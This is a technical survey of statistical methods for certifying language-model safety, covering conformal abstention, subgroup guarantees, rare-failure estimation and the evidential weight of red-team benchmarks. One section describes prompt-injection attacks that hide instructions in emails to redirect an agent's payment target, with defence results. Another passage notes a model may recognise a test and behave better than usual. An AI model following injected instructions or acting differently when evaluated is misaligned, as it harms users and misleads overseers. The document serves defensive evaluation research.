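With a failure rate of μ = 0.24 and a target of α = 0.10, the system has to withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of its outputs. These figures are from Kotte's study, for a 72-billion-parameter model that extracts names from news text. In 1,000 outputs with 240 failures, a system with a perfect score would withhold 156 failures and release the other 84 among 844 outputs, a failure rate just under 10%. A 3-billion-parameter model fails 42% of the time on the same task, which raises the floor to 35.6%. If the loss can never exceed some M below 1, the floor rises to (μ − α)/(M − α).

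When failures are rare, the floor on the share of outputs withheld is low, and the quality of the score matters far more. With an unsafe rate of 1.5% and a target of 1%, the floor is only 0.5%. Suppose the tenth of outputs that the score ranks riskiest contains half of the unsafe ones. Withholding that tenth lowers the unsafe rate among released outputs to 0.83%, but a tenth is about twenty times the floor.

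### How often certification succeeds

Kotte's 2026 study also shows how often real models can meet such targets. It used six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets covering name extraction, question answering, multiple-choice questions and structured records. Each task had up to six confidence scores, including how often ten sampled answers agreed with the model's main answer. This gave 179 combinations of model, dataset and score, each tested at four targets from 5% to 20%, for the 716 configurations in the earlier comparison of the three bounds. Each log used 60% of the data, and the study applied fixed-sequence testing over a grid of 200 thresholds with δ = 10%.

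| Target | Configurations | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |
| 30% | 179 | 42 | 35 | 41 |
| 40% | 179 | 57 | 48 | 55 |

Even the best method certified only 11% of configurations at the strict targets. In most tasks the models failed too often. On one set of open-ended questions the average error rate was 80%, so a 10% target would have required withholding at least 78% of answers. Of the 80 configurations that betting certified, 72 were among the 88 whose losses varied little. The structured records, which had a low average loss, belong to this group and needed no abstention. Many of the certificates therefore confirmed that a system already met its target without a filter.

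Starting the tests at the strictest threshold that released at least 20 outputs probably prevented some certificates too. At a 10% target, even a set with no failures needs 150 outputs to pass with Kotte's version of Hoeffding's bound, 71 with empirical Bernstein and 49 with betting. If the first set was smaller than the bound required, testing stopped there, even if looser thresholds would have passed.

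Small sets also help explain why Hoeffding's bound overtakes empirical Bernstein at relaxed targets. With 20 outputs, Hoeffding's margin is 27 percentage points, while the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound alone is 37. A set of 20 with no failures can therefore pass a 30% target with Hoeffding's bound but not with empirical Bernstein. Kotte also attributes the reversal to this term, and recommends Bernstein or betting bounds for strict targets. In the main run, no configuration certified at a strict target had a failure rate above that target on the test data.

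### What developers have controlled in language models

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) was an early adaptation of these methods to free text, where nobody can list every possible answer. Its method samples answers from a model until the collection probably contains an acceptable one. It uses one threshold to reject answers that are too similar to earlier ones, another to reject answers of low estimated quality, and a third to decide when to stop. Learn then Test calibrates all three together. The guarantee does not identify which answers are acceptable, so someone still has to find one. The paper applied the method to question answering, summaries and radiology reports.

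In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto introduced conformal factuality, which breaks an answer into separate claims and removes the least certain ones until the rest is correct with the chosen probability. Conformal abstention, from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues in the same year, decides whether the model should answer. It bounds the probability that the model answers and is wrong, which is a leak rate.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the error rate among the answers a model gives is more useful, and reports that on average 75% of those answers were correct across six datasets. However, its guarantee is incomplete because the proof treats the share of correct answers in the log as the model's true accuracy, which leaves out the error from using a finite log.

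*Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) reports answering 77% of questions with a 2% error rate. This result looks stronger but has less support, because the 2% describes performance on the test data and is not a guarantee. The method compares the probability a model gives each word with the probability a simpler baseline gives it. The published formula for the threshold uses only the average and spread of this comparison. It doesn't use correctness labels or the target error rate, so it would give the same threshold for a 2% target as for a 20% one.

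*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) shows how much the achievable target depends on the task. Its method decides, one case at a time, whether a model should act on its answer. The table gives the share of cases in which the model acted, with the error rate among those cases in brackets.

| Target | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Medical exam questions (MedQA) | Legal questions (CaseHOLD) |
|---|---|---|---|
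| 5% | 71.7% (2.6%) | none | none |
| 10% | 94.4% (3.8%) | none | none |
| 15% | 99.0% (5.0%) | 29.4% (11.4%) | none |
| 20% | 99.5% (5.0%) | 39.4% (11.4%) | 23.2% (14.4%) |
| 30% | 99.8% (5.0%) | 82.1% (25.7%) | 75.1% (27.3%) |

"None" means that no threshold met the target, so the model never acted. The error rate stayed below the target in all 480 test streams across the eight benchmarks. But a hospital that wanted an error rate of at most 10% on questions like MedQA's would get no answers from the model.

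Withholding only part of an output can preserve some of its usefulness. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the opening steps of a model's reasoning, up to the first step whose risk score is above a threshold, and sends the rest to review or repair. Loosening the threshold never removes steps, so it cannot lower the chance of keeping an error, and ordinary conformal risk control applies. At a 5% target on arithmetic problems, the cut-off point missed the true end of the correct steps by 2.3% on average, compared with 4.5% for a method that keeps or discards the whole reasoning. The guarantee is marginal and counts only errors that the annotators marked. *Conf-Gen*, a 2026 framework, extends conformal risk control to other properties, such as whether a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions.

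### What happens to withheld requests

A system that withholds every output meets any target, so the certificate needs to include the share of outputs released. But that share doesn't show which requests went unanswered or whether the withheld answers were mostly harmless.

The system may also retry requests whose answers were withheld, which can push the unsafe rate above the target. Suppose 90% of requests are easy, and the system always releases its answers to them, of which 0.5% are unsafe. For the other 10%, the filter withholds nine answers in ten, and one in ten of those it releases is unsafe. If each request gets one attempt, 0.60% of released answers are unsafe, which is below a 1% target. If the system instead generates new answers until one passes, every request gets an answer and 1.45% of those answers are unsafe, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. The developer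 should therefore count the whole request, including retries, as one episode.

Passing withheld outputs to a person also has risks. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) warns that sending every uncertain action to users trains them to approve alerts without checking them. Its guard for AI agents can execute an action, ask the user or refuse. This may reduce the number of alerts, but operators set the threshold by hand, with no statistical guarantee.

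The failure rate should also include the reviewers' mistakes. If 2% of outputs are unsafe and the filter lets through 0.5%, the other 1.5% go to reviewers. Reviewers who catch 60% of these let through another 0.6% of all outputs. The total is 1.1%, which exceeds a 1% target even though the filter alone meets it. To certify the filter and the reviewers together, the developer needs a log of what reached the user.

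## Does a bound on the average protect every kind of request?

Every bound so far limits the average unsafe rate over all traffic, which can be low even when the rate for one kind of request is high. Suppose 5% of an assistant's requests are in Welsh. If 20% of the answers to those requests are unsafe and all other answers are safe, the overall unsafe rate is only 0.05 × 20% = 1%.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 logged episodes in the running example are in Welsh, and all five unsafe episodes are among them.

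| Episodes | Number | Unsafe | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 5 | 1.05% |
| Other languages | 950 | 0 | 0.31% |
| Welsh | 50 | 5 | 19.9% |

The overall certificate is valid, but it is of little use to a Welsh speaker. It implies only that the Welsh rate is at most 1.05%/0.05, or 21%. In general, if the average rate is at most U, the rate in a group that makes up a share p of the traffic is at most U/p.

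Conformal guarantees have the same gap. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a predictor that errs 5% of the time overall, but 10% of the time for men and never for women. A guarantee is conditional on the input if it holds for each input separately. Basic conformal prediction averages over both logs and requests. A PAC certificate removes only the averaging over logs, so it is still not conditional on the input.

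### Why no method can protect every single prompt

Vovk, building on a proof by Lei and Wasserman, showed that a 95% guarantee that holds for every prompt is useless without further assumptions. For almost any new prompt, the method would have to include "unsafe" among the possible labels at least 95% of the time, even if the assistant is never unsafe.

To see why, suppose a method ruled out "unsafe" for some prompt more than 5% of the time when given logs from a flawless assistant. A second assistant could behave identically except on that prompt and a few near-copies, where it always fails. If those prompts are rare enough, its log will almost never contain one, so the method would return the same prediction and be wrong about that prompt more than 5% of the time.

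Estimating each prompt's own unsafe probability doesn't avoid the problem. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies a weaker goal, an interval for this probability that is right 95% of the time on average over new prompts. If an assistant is unsafe with probability 1% on every prompt, Barber's formula implies that an assumption-free upper bound must average at least 10%, however long the log is.

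These results assume that no exact prompt has a positive probability of recurring. If one does, the developer can bound its unsafe-output rate using only the logged episodes with that prompt. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds that assumption-free intervals can become narrow when the number of distinct inputs M is far below n², where n is the number of logged episodes, but not when M is far above it. For a log of 1,000 episodes, n² is a million. An assistant that accepts only 500 fixed questions is well below that threshold, while one that accepts free text is far above it.

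A developer might settle for protecting every group that makes up at least a share s of traffic. A crude way to keep the unsafe rate in each such group below α is to keep the overall rate below αs. To keep every group with at least 5% of traffic below 1%, the overall rate must be below 0.05%, which takes 5,990 clean episodes to certify instead of the 299 needed for an overall rate below 1%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves that no assumption-free method does essentially better for prediction intervals. Unsafe rates raise the same difficulty, because "every group" includes the one made up of only the requests on which the assistant fails.

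Restricting the groups to a simple enough collection can help. Barber and colleagues measure a collection's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. If each prompt is a list of 1,000 numbers and the groups are balls of similar prompts, the VC dimension is 1,001. Their negative result then applies to logs of up to 499 episodes. With s at 5%, their positive result requires well over five million episodes, before multiplying by a constant that they don't state.

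Assumptions about the data can also make further guarantees possible. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method by Zhang and Candès that gives approximate guarantees for both the log and the input if the conformal scores follow a mixture distribution.

### Groups named in advance

A developer who can name the groups beforehand can treat each one as a separate population. The developer sorts the log by group, computes a bound or threshold from each group's episodes, and applies it to new requests from that group. Vovk proves that the conformal guarantee then holds within every group if the episodes are exchangeable. Groups can have different targets. If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the most cautious threshold among the groups a request belongs to.

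Bounding each group separately requires more data. Certifying Welsh requests at 1% takes 299 clean Welsh episodes. A random sample of all traffic would need about 5,980 episodes to contain that many, so it is much more efficient to sample Welsh requests directly. If the developer wants 20 groups to meet the target simultaneously with 95% confidence, each one gets δ/20 and needs 597 clean episodes, for a total of 11,940.

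That is more than the 5,990 clean episodes that would protect every group with a 5% share through the overall rate alone. Bounding only the overall rate can therefore take fewer episodes when an assistant almost never fails. But an assistant with an unsafe rate of 0.3% in every group meets a 1% target in each one but could almost never pass an overall test at 0.05%, so separate certificates are the practical choice for it.

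The developer has to choose the groups before seeing the labels, and if each group has its own threshold, the system has to be able to tell which group a request belongs to. A group's average unsafe-output rate can still be low when the rate is high for some kinds of request within it. For example, a certificate for all Welsh requests may not show that Welsh requests about medicines are the dangerous ones.

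### Separate limits for the arguments of a tool call

An AI agent acts by calling tools and giving them arguments, such as the account number and amount for a payment. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, for example to replace the account number with their own. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits for arguments with different roles. A "target" is where an action goes, a "credential" gives access, and "content" is text such as the body of an email. The paper counts violations per argument. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes an argument against the user's intent and the system lets it through.

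Suppose every call has ten arguments, one of which is a target, and 1% of calls contain exactly one violation. The overall violation rate is then 0.1% of arguments. If the violations are all in the content, no targets are wrong, but if they are all in the targets, 1% of targets are wrong. A controller cannot distinguish these cases if it receives only overall violation counts and risk scores that look the same in both. To guarantee that at most 1% of targets are wrong, it must hold the overall rate to 0.1%. More generally, if a role makes up a fraction p of arguments and its violation rate must not exceed α, the overall budget has to be αp. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, targets were about 12% of arguments, so an overall budget of 1% could allow about 8% of targets to be wrong.

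The method applies conformal risk control to each role separately. It scores each argument by how much more the argument resembles the untrusted text than it resembles the user's request. If the score is above the role's threshold, the system restores a trusted value, blocks the argument or asks for help.

They tested this on recorded runs from two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. On InjecAgent with GPT-4o-mini, a single limit for the whole call kept violations at 2.9% of all arguments, below the 10% allowed, but it let through every attacked target, while separate limits let through none. The next table shows results for all six models.

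| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if trusted values are restored | Harmless arguments changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One conformal limit per call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| One fixed threshold for all arguments | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate conformal limit per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

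The comparison is not quite even, because the budget was 10% for the limit per call but 1% or 2% for the targets. A fairer test used four ways of setting a single threshold, each meant to allow at most 1% of targets. Each exceeded this on at least one model, and the worst reached 21.2%, while separate limits stayed between 0.0% and 0.3%. The score in this test relied on reading the attacker's text, which a real system could not do.

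Separate limits are restrictive partly because the logs are short, with between 145 and 531 targets per model. A 1% budget allows no violations in a log of 145 targets and four in a log of 531. Much of the benefit seems to come from separating the roles, not from the conformal step. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same thresholds to new models and attacks, ordinary fixed thresholds for each role met the budget as reliably as conformal ones.

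Credentials were too rare to certify on their own. Some calibration sets had none and the largest had 22, so the method pooled credentials with targets and commands. The resulting guarantee is again an average, so it could hold even if the rate among credentials were high. Certifying a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 credentials, and all six models together supplied only about 91.

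The frequency of attacks also matters. In the AgentDojo tests, attackers had tried to change 85% to 94% of targets. If they tried to change only 0.5% in real use, the violation rate would be at most 0.5% even if every attack succeeded, so a system with no protection would meet a 1% budget. Calibrating only on attacked arguments avoids this problem because it limits the share of attacks that succeed, however common attacks are.

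### How many responses before an unsafe one?

A prompt that looks harmless at first may eventually produce a toxic response if users keep asking for new ones. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) define the time to unsafe sampling, T, as the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one, and compute a lower bound L on T for each prompt. For example, if each response to a prompt is independently unsafe with probability 0.1%, T is at least 106 with 90% probability.

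The difficulty is that T is often too large to observe. If a developer generates ten responses and all are safe, the log shows only that T is more than ten. Medical researchers face the same problem, called censoring, when a trial ends before some patients have died. Here, however, the developer decides when to stop, and so knows the probability of observing each prompt for long enough. The method works as follows:

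1. Train a model to predict, for each prompt and various probabilities τ, the number of responses by which an unsafe one will have appeared with probability τ.
2. For each calibration prompt, fix a maximum number of responses and a probability of sampling the prompt at all, before generating anything.
3. Generate responses until one is unsafe or the maximum is reached.
4. For each τ, estimate how often the predicted number is too high. A prompt that had a one in four chance of selection counts four times, to stand in for similar prompts left out.
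5. Use the largest τ for which this estimate, and the estimates for all smaller τ, are at most α.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, T is then at least L for a new prompt with probability at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ)/n),

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest weight. (The full theorem takes the worst value over τ.) The prompts must be i.i.d., but successive responses to one prompt may depend on each other. The square root is slack, and it can be large. With 1,000 prompts, δ = 5% and all weights equal to 1, it is 14.5 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees only 75.5%.

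Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences whose first halves serve as prompts. They generated about 30 million completions with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and used the Detoxify classifier to label each one toxic or not. The method stayed close to its 90% target at every sampling budget, and larger budgets gave higher, more useful bounds. The model's uncalibrated predictions were too cautious. A simpler scheme, which set the maximum number of responses without regard to the prompt, missed the target at small budgets.

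The test used about 19,900 calibration prompts. With that many prompts and δ = 5%, the slack is 3.2 points if all weights are 1 and 17.6 points if the largest weight is 10. The observed coverage was therefore probably much better than the theorem could guarantee.

Although each prompt gets its own bound, the 90% coverage is still an average over prompts. The bounds could be too high for every prompt in a dangerous tenth of the traffic and correct for all the others. Davidov and colleagues warn that a developer can't assume 90% coverage among prompts selected for their especially high or low bounds. A company would be making that assumption if it lifted its usage limits for the prompts with the highest bounds.

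### The worst cases of a graded loss

When losses are graded, an average can also hide severe failures. Suppose assistant A has a loss of 0.01 in every episode, while assistant B has a loss of 1 in one episode out of 100 and 0 in the rest. Both have an average loss of 0.01. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 95% level is the average loss over the worst 5% of episodes. It is 0.01 for A and 0.2 for B, because a fifth of the episodes in B's worst 5% have a loss of 1. The 95th percentile ranks them the other way, at 0.01 for A and 0 for B. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, prefer CVaR to a percentile because a percentile ignores how bad the losses beyond it are.

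A limit on CVaR also protects every group with at least 5% of the traffic, including groups nobody has named, because no such group can have a higher average loss than the worst 5% of episodes. With yes-or-no losses, this is equivalent to the crude method, since CVaR is then R/0.05 for any R up to 5%. CVaR is more useful for graded losses. For example, Assistant A would meet a 1% limit on CVaR, although its average loss is far above the 0.05% that the crude method would require.

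Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extend conformal risk control from the mean to CVaR. At level β, the CVaR of a loss L is the smallest value over all numbers t of

t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/(1 − β).

For any fixed t, this is the mean of a transformed loss that increases with L. The developer can therefore choose t on separate data and apply the usual rule to the transformed losses. A poor choice of t makes the result more cautious but not invalid. The guarantee holds on average over logs, as in ordinary conformal risk control.

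The transformation also magnifies the worst possible loss that the rule adds to the log. At the 95% level, a maximum loss of 1 can become as large as 20. Even if every logged loss is zero, a log of 1,000 episodes can't support a CVaR target below 2.0%, compared with a limit of 0.1% for the mean.

Yeh and colleagues also build this calibration step into the model's training, so that the model learns to perform well under the limit. They report better average performance than when they calibrate after training, both in finding tumours on medical images and in trading with battery storage. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) extends risk control to other ways of weighting the worst outcomes and tests it on simulated vehicles avoiding obstacles. The weights depend on the true distribution of losses,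 which Eom and Ersal have to estimate.

Chen and colleagues aim for a PAC guarantee on CVaR instead. For each prompt, a language model generates several responses, and both people and a classifier rate how toxic each one is. The method uses a threshold on the classifier's score to select which responses to keep, and the loss is the worst human rating among those kept. It chooses the threshold as risk-controlling prediction sets do, but with an upper confidence bound on CVaR instead of on the mean loss. The classifier doesn't have to agree with people, because the human ratings determine the threshold.

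Chen and colleagues promise finite-sample guarantees, but the theorem for their main method holds only in the limit of a large log. The bound uses a normal approximation, and with 1,000 prompts the worst 5% are only 50 prompts. They also describe more conservative bounds that avoid the approximation. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of losses can be from the true one. For 1,000 prompts and δ = 5%, this means that up to an extra 4.3% of prompts could have the worst possible loss. Those prompts would make up most of the worst 5%, so the bound on CVaR is at least 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if every loss in the log is zero.

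## How rare a failure can finite logs rule out?

A clean log of 1,000 episodes supports a ceiling of 0.30%. For a harm such as help with making a weapon, a user may want a ceiling thousands of times lower. Turning round the formula for a clean log gives the number of episodes this takes. The bound is at most α when

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α),

which by the rule of three is about 3/α at 95% confidence.

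| Ceiling | Clean episodes, 95% confidence | Clean episodes, 99% confidence | Episodes if one is unsafe, 95% confidence | Time to collect a clean log (95%) at 100,000 episodes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 | 4 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 | 43 minutes |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 30 days |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 82 years |

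Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 54% more episodes, while lowering the ceiling on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many. Someone also has to label the episodes. A reviewer who reads one a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 28 years to label three million. Developers would therefore have to rely on an automated judge, whose errors set a separate limit on how low the ceiling can go.

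A system also has to be much safer than the ceiling to reliably produce a clean log of this length. If its true rate is half the ceiling, it has only a 22% chance of producing one. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true rate of about 1/28 of the ceiling. A developer who expects a rate of half the ceiling should plan a longer log and allow some failures. With about 25.5/α episodes and up to 17 failures allowed, such a system passes 90% of the time. For a ceiling of one in a million, that is about 25.5 million episodes.

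Even a very low failure rate can produce many failures at scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, while safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands. A rate of one in a million means about 1,000 unsafe outputs in a billion queries. At a rate of one in a billion, the chance of at least one unsafe output in a billion queries is 63%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in the next N deployment episodes is below 5%, a developer needs about 58N test episodes without a failure.

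### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur's analysis of red-team evaluations, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful outputs, starts from two competing harm rates. Suppose a developer says that a new model has halved the rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. The probability of seeing no harmful outputs on AdvBench's 520 prompts is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before a run with no harmful outputs should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%.

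For a higher rate p, a lower rate rp and n independent prompts, the ratio for a clean run is

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

It gets closer to 1, meaning no evidence, as p falls. If the tester can afford at most N prompts and wants the ratio to be at most τ, then p has to be at least about

ln(1/τ) / (N(1 − r)).

With N = 100,000, r = 1/2 and τ = 1/2, this boundary is 1.4 in 100,000. For rates below it, even using the whole budget without seeing a failure cannot halve the odds of the higher rate. Kaur concludes that for such rare harms developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other evidence.

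The boundary depends on the settings and on how many independent episodes a company can afford to label. Kaur derives τ from the severity of the two possible mistakes and the odds before testing. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one needs τ = 1/100, which raises the boundary to 9.2 in 100,000. At the original settings, a company that could label a billion independent episodes would have a boundary of 1.4 in a billion.

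A confidence bound sets an upper limit on the failure rate but does not compare two rates. After 520 clean prompts the 95% bound is 0.57%, which rules out a rate of 1% but does not help to choose between 0.1% and 0.05%. Telling two nonzero rates apart takes more data than ruling out the higher one. An auditor needs 299 clean episodes to rule out 1% with 95% confidence, but 595 for a clean log to be 20 times as probable at 0.5% as at 1%. The earlier betting test with half the largest bet also needs 595. If the lower rate is zero, both calculations give 299.

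If 100,000 prompts all produce clean outputs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0 in 100,000. The boundary of 1.4 in 100,000 is lower only because halving the odds is a lenient standard. A system that fails at exactly the boundary rate would still produce 100,000 clean outputs 25% of the time, so that many clean outputs can't certify the boundary as a ceiling.

### Eight test suites

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight widely used evaluation suites. The table shows five of them and assumes that the prompts are independent.

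| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean result if the rate is 1% | Chance of a clean result if the rate is 0.1% | 95% bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | less than 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

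Seven of the eight suites are large enough to rule out a 1% harm rate, but none can rule out 0.1%. They do worse at comparing models. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 14.9% with XSTest to 59.3% with SafetyBench. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. These figures depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed harm rates, so they don't measure the quality of the suites. XSTest tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

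The same calculation shows that clean results are strong evidence about common harms. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as probable if the rate of harmful outputs is 0.5% as if it is 1%. Kaur calculates that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence for the lower rate as a run with exactly one harmful output (3.8 bits against 2.8).

At these rates, a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis. In 520 prompts, one would expect 5.2 failures at a rate of 1% and 2.6 at 0.5%, so a log with just one failure is about seven times as probable at the lower rate. For a single failure to favour the higher rate and still be weaker evidence than a clean log, the higher rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27%, with the lower rate again half of it. In that range, neither result changes the odds by more than a factor of two.

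Stronger attacks can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if unsafe models gave unsafe outputs on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Developers therefore need to measure how often an attack succeeds against both kinds of model, and almost none report the rate for models known to be unsafe. The evidence is also weaker if a model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Even a campaign that separates unsafe from acceptable models very well does not put an upper bound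 on the unsafe rate in ordinary traffic.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting treats all safe outputs alike, although some queries come much closer than others to producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues measure this difference with a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that an output sampled for that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A developer can estimate it by sampling many outputs or, for one specific harmful text, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

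The method takes the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and extrapolates to larger numbers of queries. It relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The tenfold increase in queries moves the exponent a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will do the same, so the exponent becomes −2.7 for one query in 10,000 and −1.8 for one in 100,000, or probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%.

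Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. By comparison, a 95% certificate may be too low in at most 5% of logs. The forecasts have no error margins and are sensitive to which ten queries happen to have the highest elicitation probabilities. The tests covered deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation, with queries from the same distribution.

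This makes the method more useful as a warning than as a certificate. If it predicts that some query will soon produce a harmful answer, a developer can act while every logged output is still safe.

### Making failures more common on purpose

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q in which failures are more common than in the real distribution p, then weights each failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the difference. For example, if an unsafe input is 100,000 times as probable under q as under p, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. The average of these weights over all samples, with safe ones counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate.

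Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating rare failure rates on small models with one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant that the model chose a particular token as its next output. They selected tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs per model and input distribution. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling did best. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating into its tail also beat plain sampling.

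An unbiased estimate can be far too low in most runs. Suppose a system has two kinds of failure, an obvious one with probability one in a billion and a hidden one with probability one in a million. The search finds the obvious kind and makes it common under q, but leaves the hidden kind's probability unchanged. With 65,536 samples per run, about 94% of runs contain no hidden failures and give an estimate near one in a billion, about a thousand times too low. The other 6% give estimates far above one in a million, which makes the average correct.

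Getting an upper bound this way requires a limit on the weight of every possible unsafe input. If n samples from q are all safe, the failure rate under q is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. If every unsafe input has a weight of at most W, the real failure rate is at most about 3W/n. This improves on plain counting only if W is below 1, meaning q makes every unsafe input more probable, including those nobody has found. The developer cannot check this condition from the samples.

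*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a given query. It changes the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and reweights them by how probable they are under the original model. This gives precise estimates from fewer samples when the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, the estimate can be too low, as in the example with two kinds of failure.

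*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up to Wu and Hilton's study, points out that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs and so returns an estimate of zero. The best of the activation methods avoids this by splitting each recorded activation into two parts and recombining parts from different inputs, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. Because it treats the parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated, it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Parulekar and Liu propose a less biased method that approaches the rare event in stages. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates are much worse than overestimates, as they usually are for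 a safety auditor, the older method's upward bias can make it the better choice.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also works in stages. It breaks a probability of one in 100,000 into five steps of about one in ten, which takes about 100,000 samples, compared with ten million for direct sampling at similar precision. The paper calls its guarantee an upper envelope, but the guarantee bounds the true probability only from below. At 95% confidence, the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate. The guarantee sets no limit on how much higher it could be, so an estimator that always returned zero would satisfy it.

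Their test on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) also involved events that were less rare than they seem. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the calculation made successful attacks rare by multiplying these rates by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000.

### A certain lower bound

Nazeri and colleagues searched for harmful answers directly. For a single prompt, all possible answers form a tree that branches at each word piece, and the model assigns a probability to every branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the corresponding answer. Their algorithm uses the model's internal activations to explore the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. When a partial answer is already harmful, the algorithm adds that partial answer's probability to a running total and stops exploring that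 branch.

The total is a lower bound on the probability of harm for that prompt. It involves no confidence level, because the algorithm adds up exact probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample. If the algorithm explores the wrong branches, the bound is lower than it could be but still correct.

In one experiment, a small model (Llama 3.2 3B) received a request for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 generated word pieces. At a temperature of 1.0, the search showed that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 × 10^−7. With the same budget, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers and gave a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 5.2%, about five orders of magnitude higher. For a similar prompt to Phi-4, the lower bound was about 2 × 10^−14 and the upper bound was 26.4%. The upper bounds are high because 1,000 word pieces are enough for only about 70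 answers in the first case and 12 in the second.

Such a bound can disprove a claimed ceiling on the harm rate. For example, the search would refute a developer's claim that the harm rate for the first prompt was below one in ten million. But the certainty depends on the labels. In this experiment, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so the bound applies only to answers containing those words.

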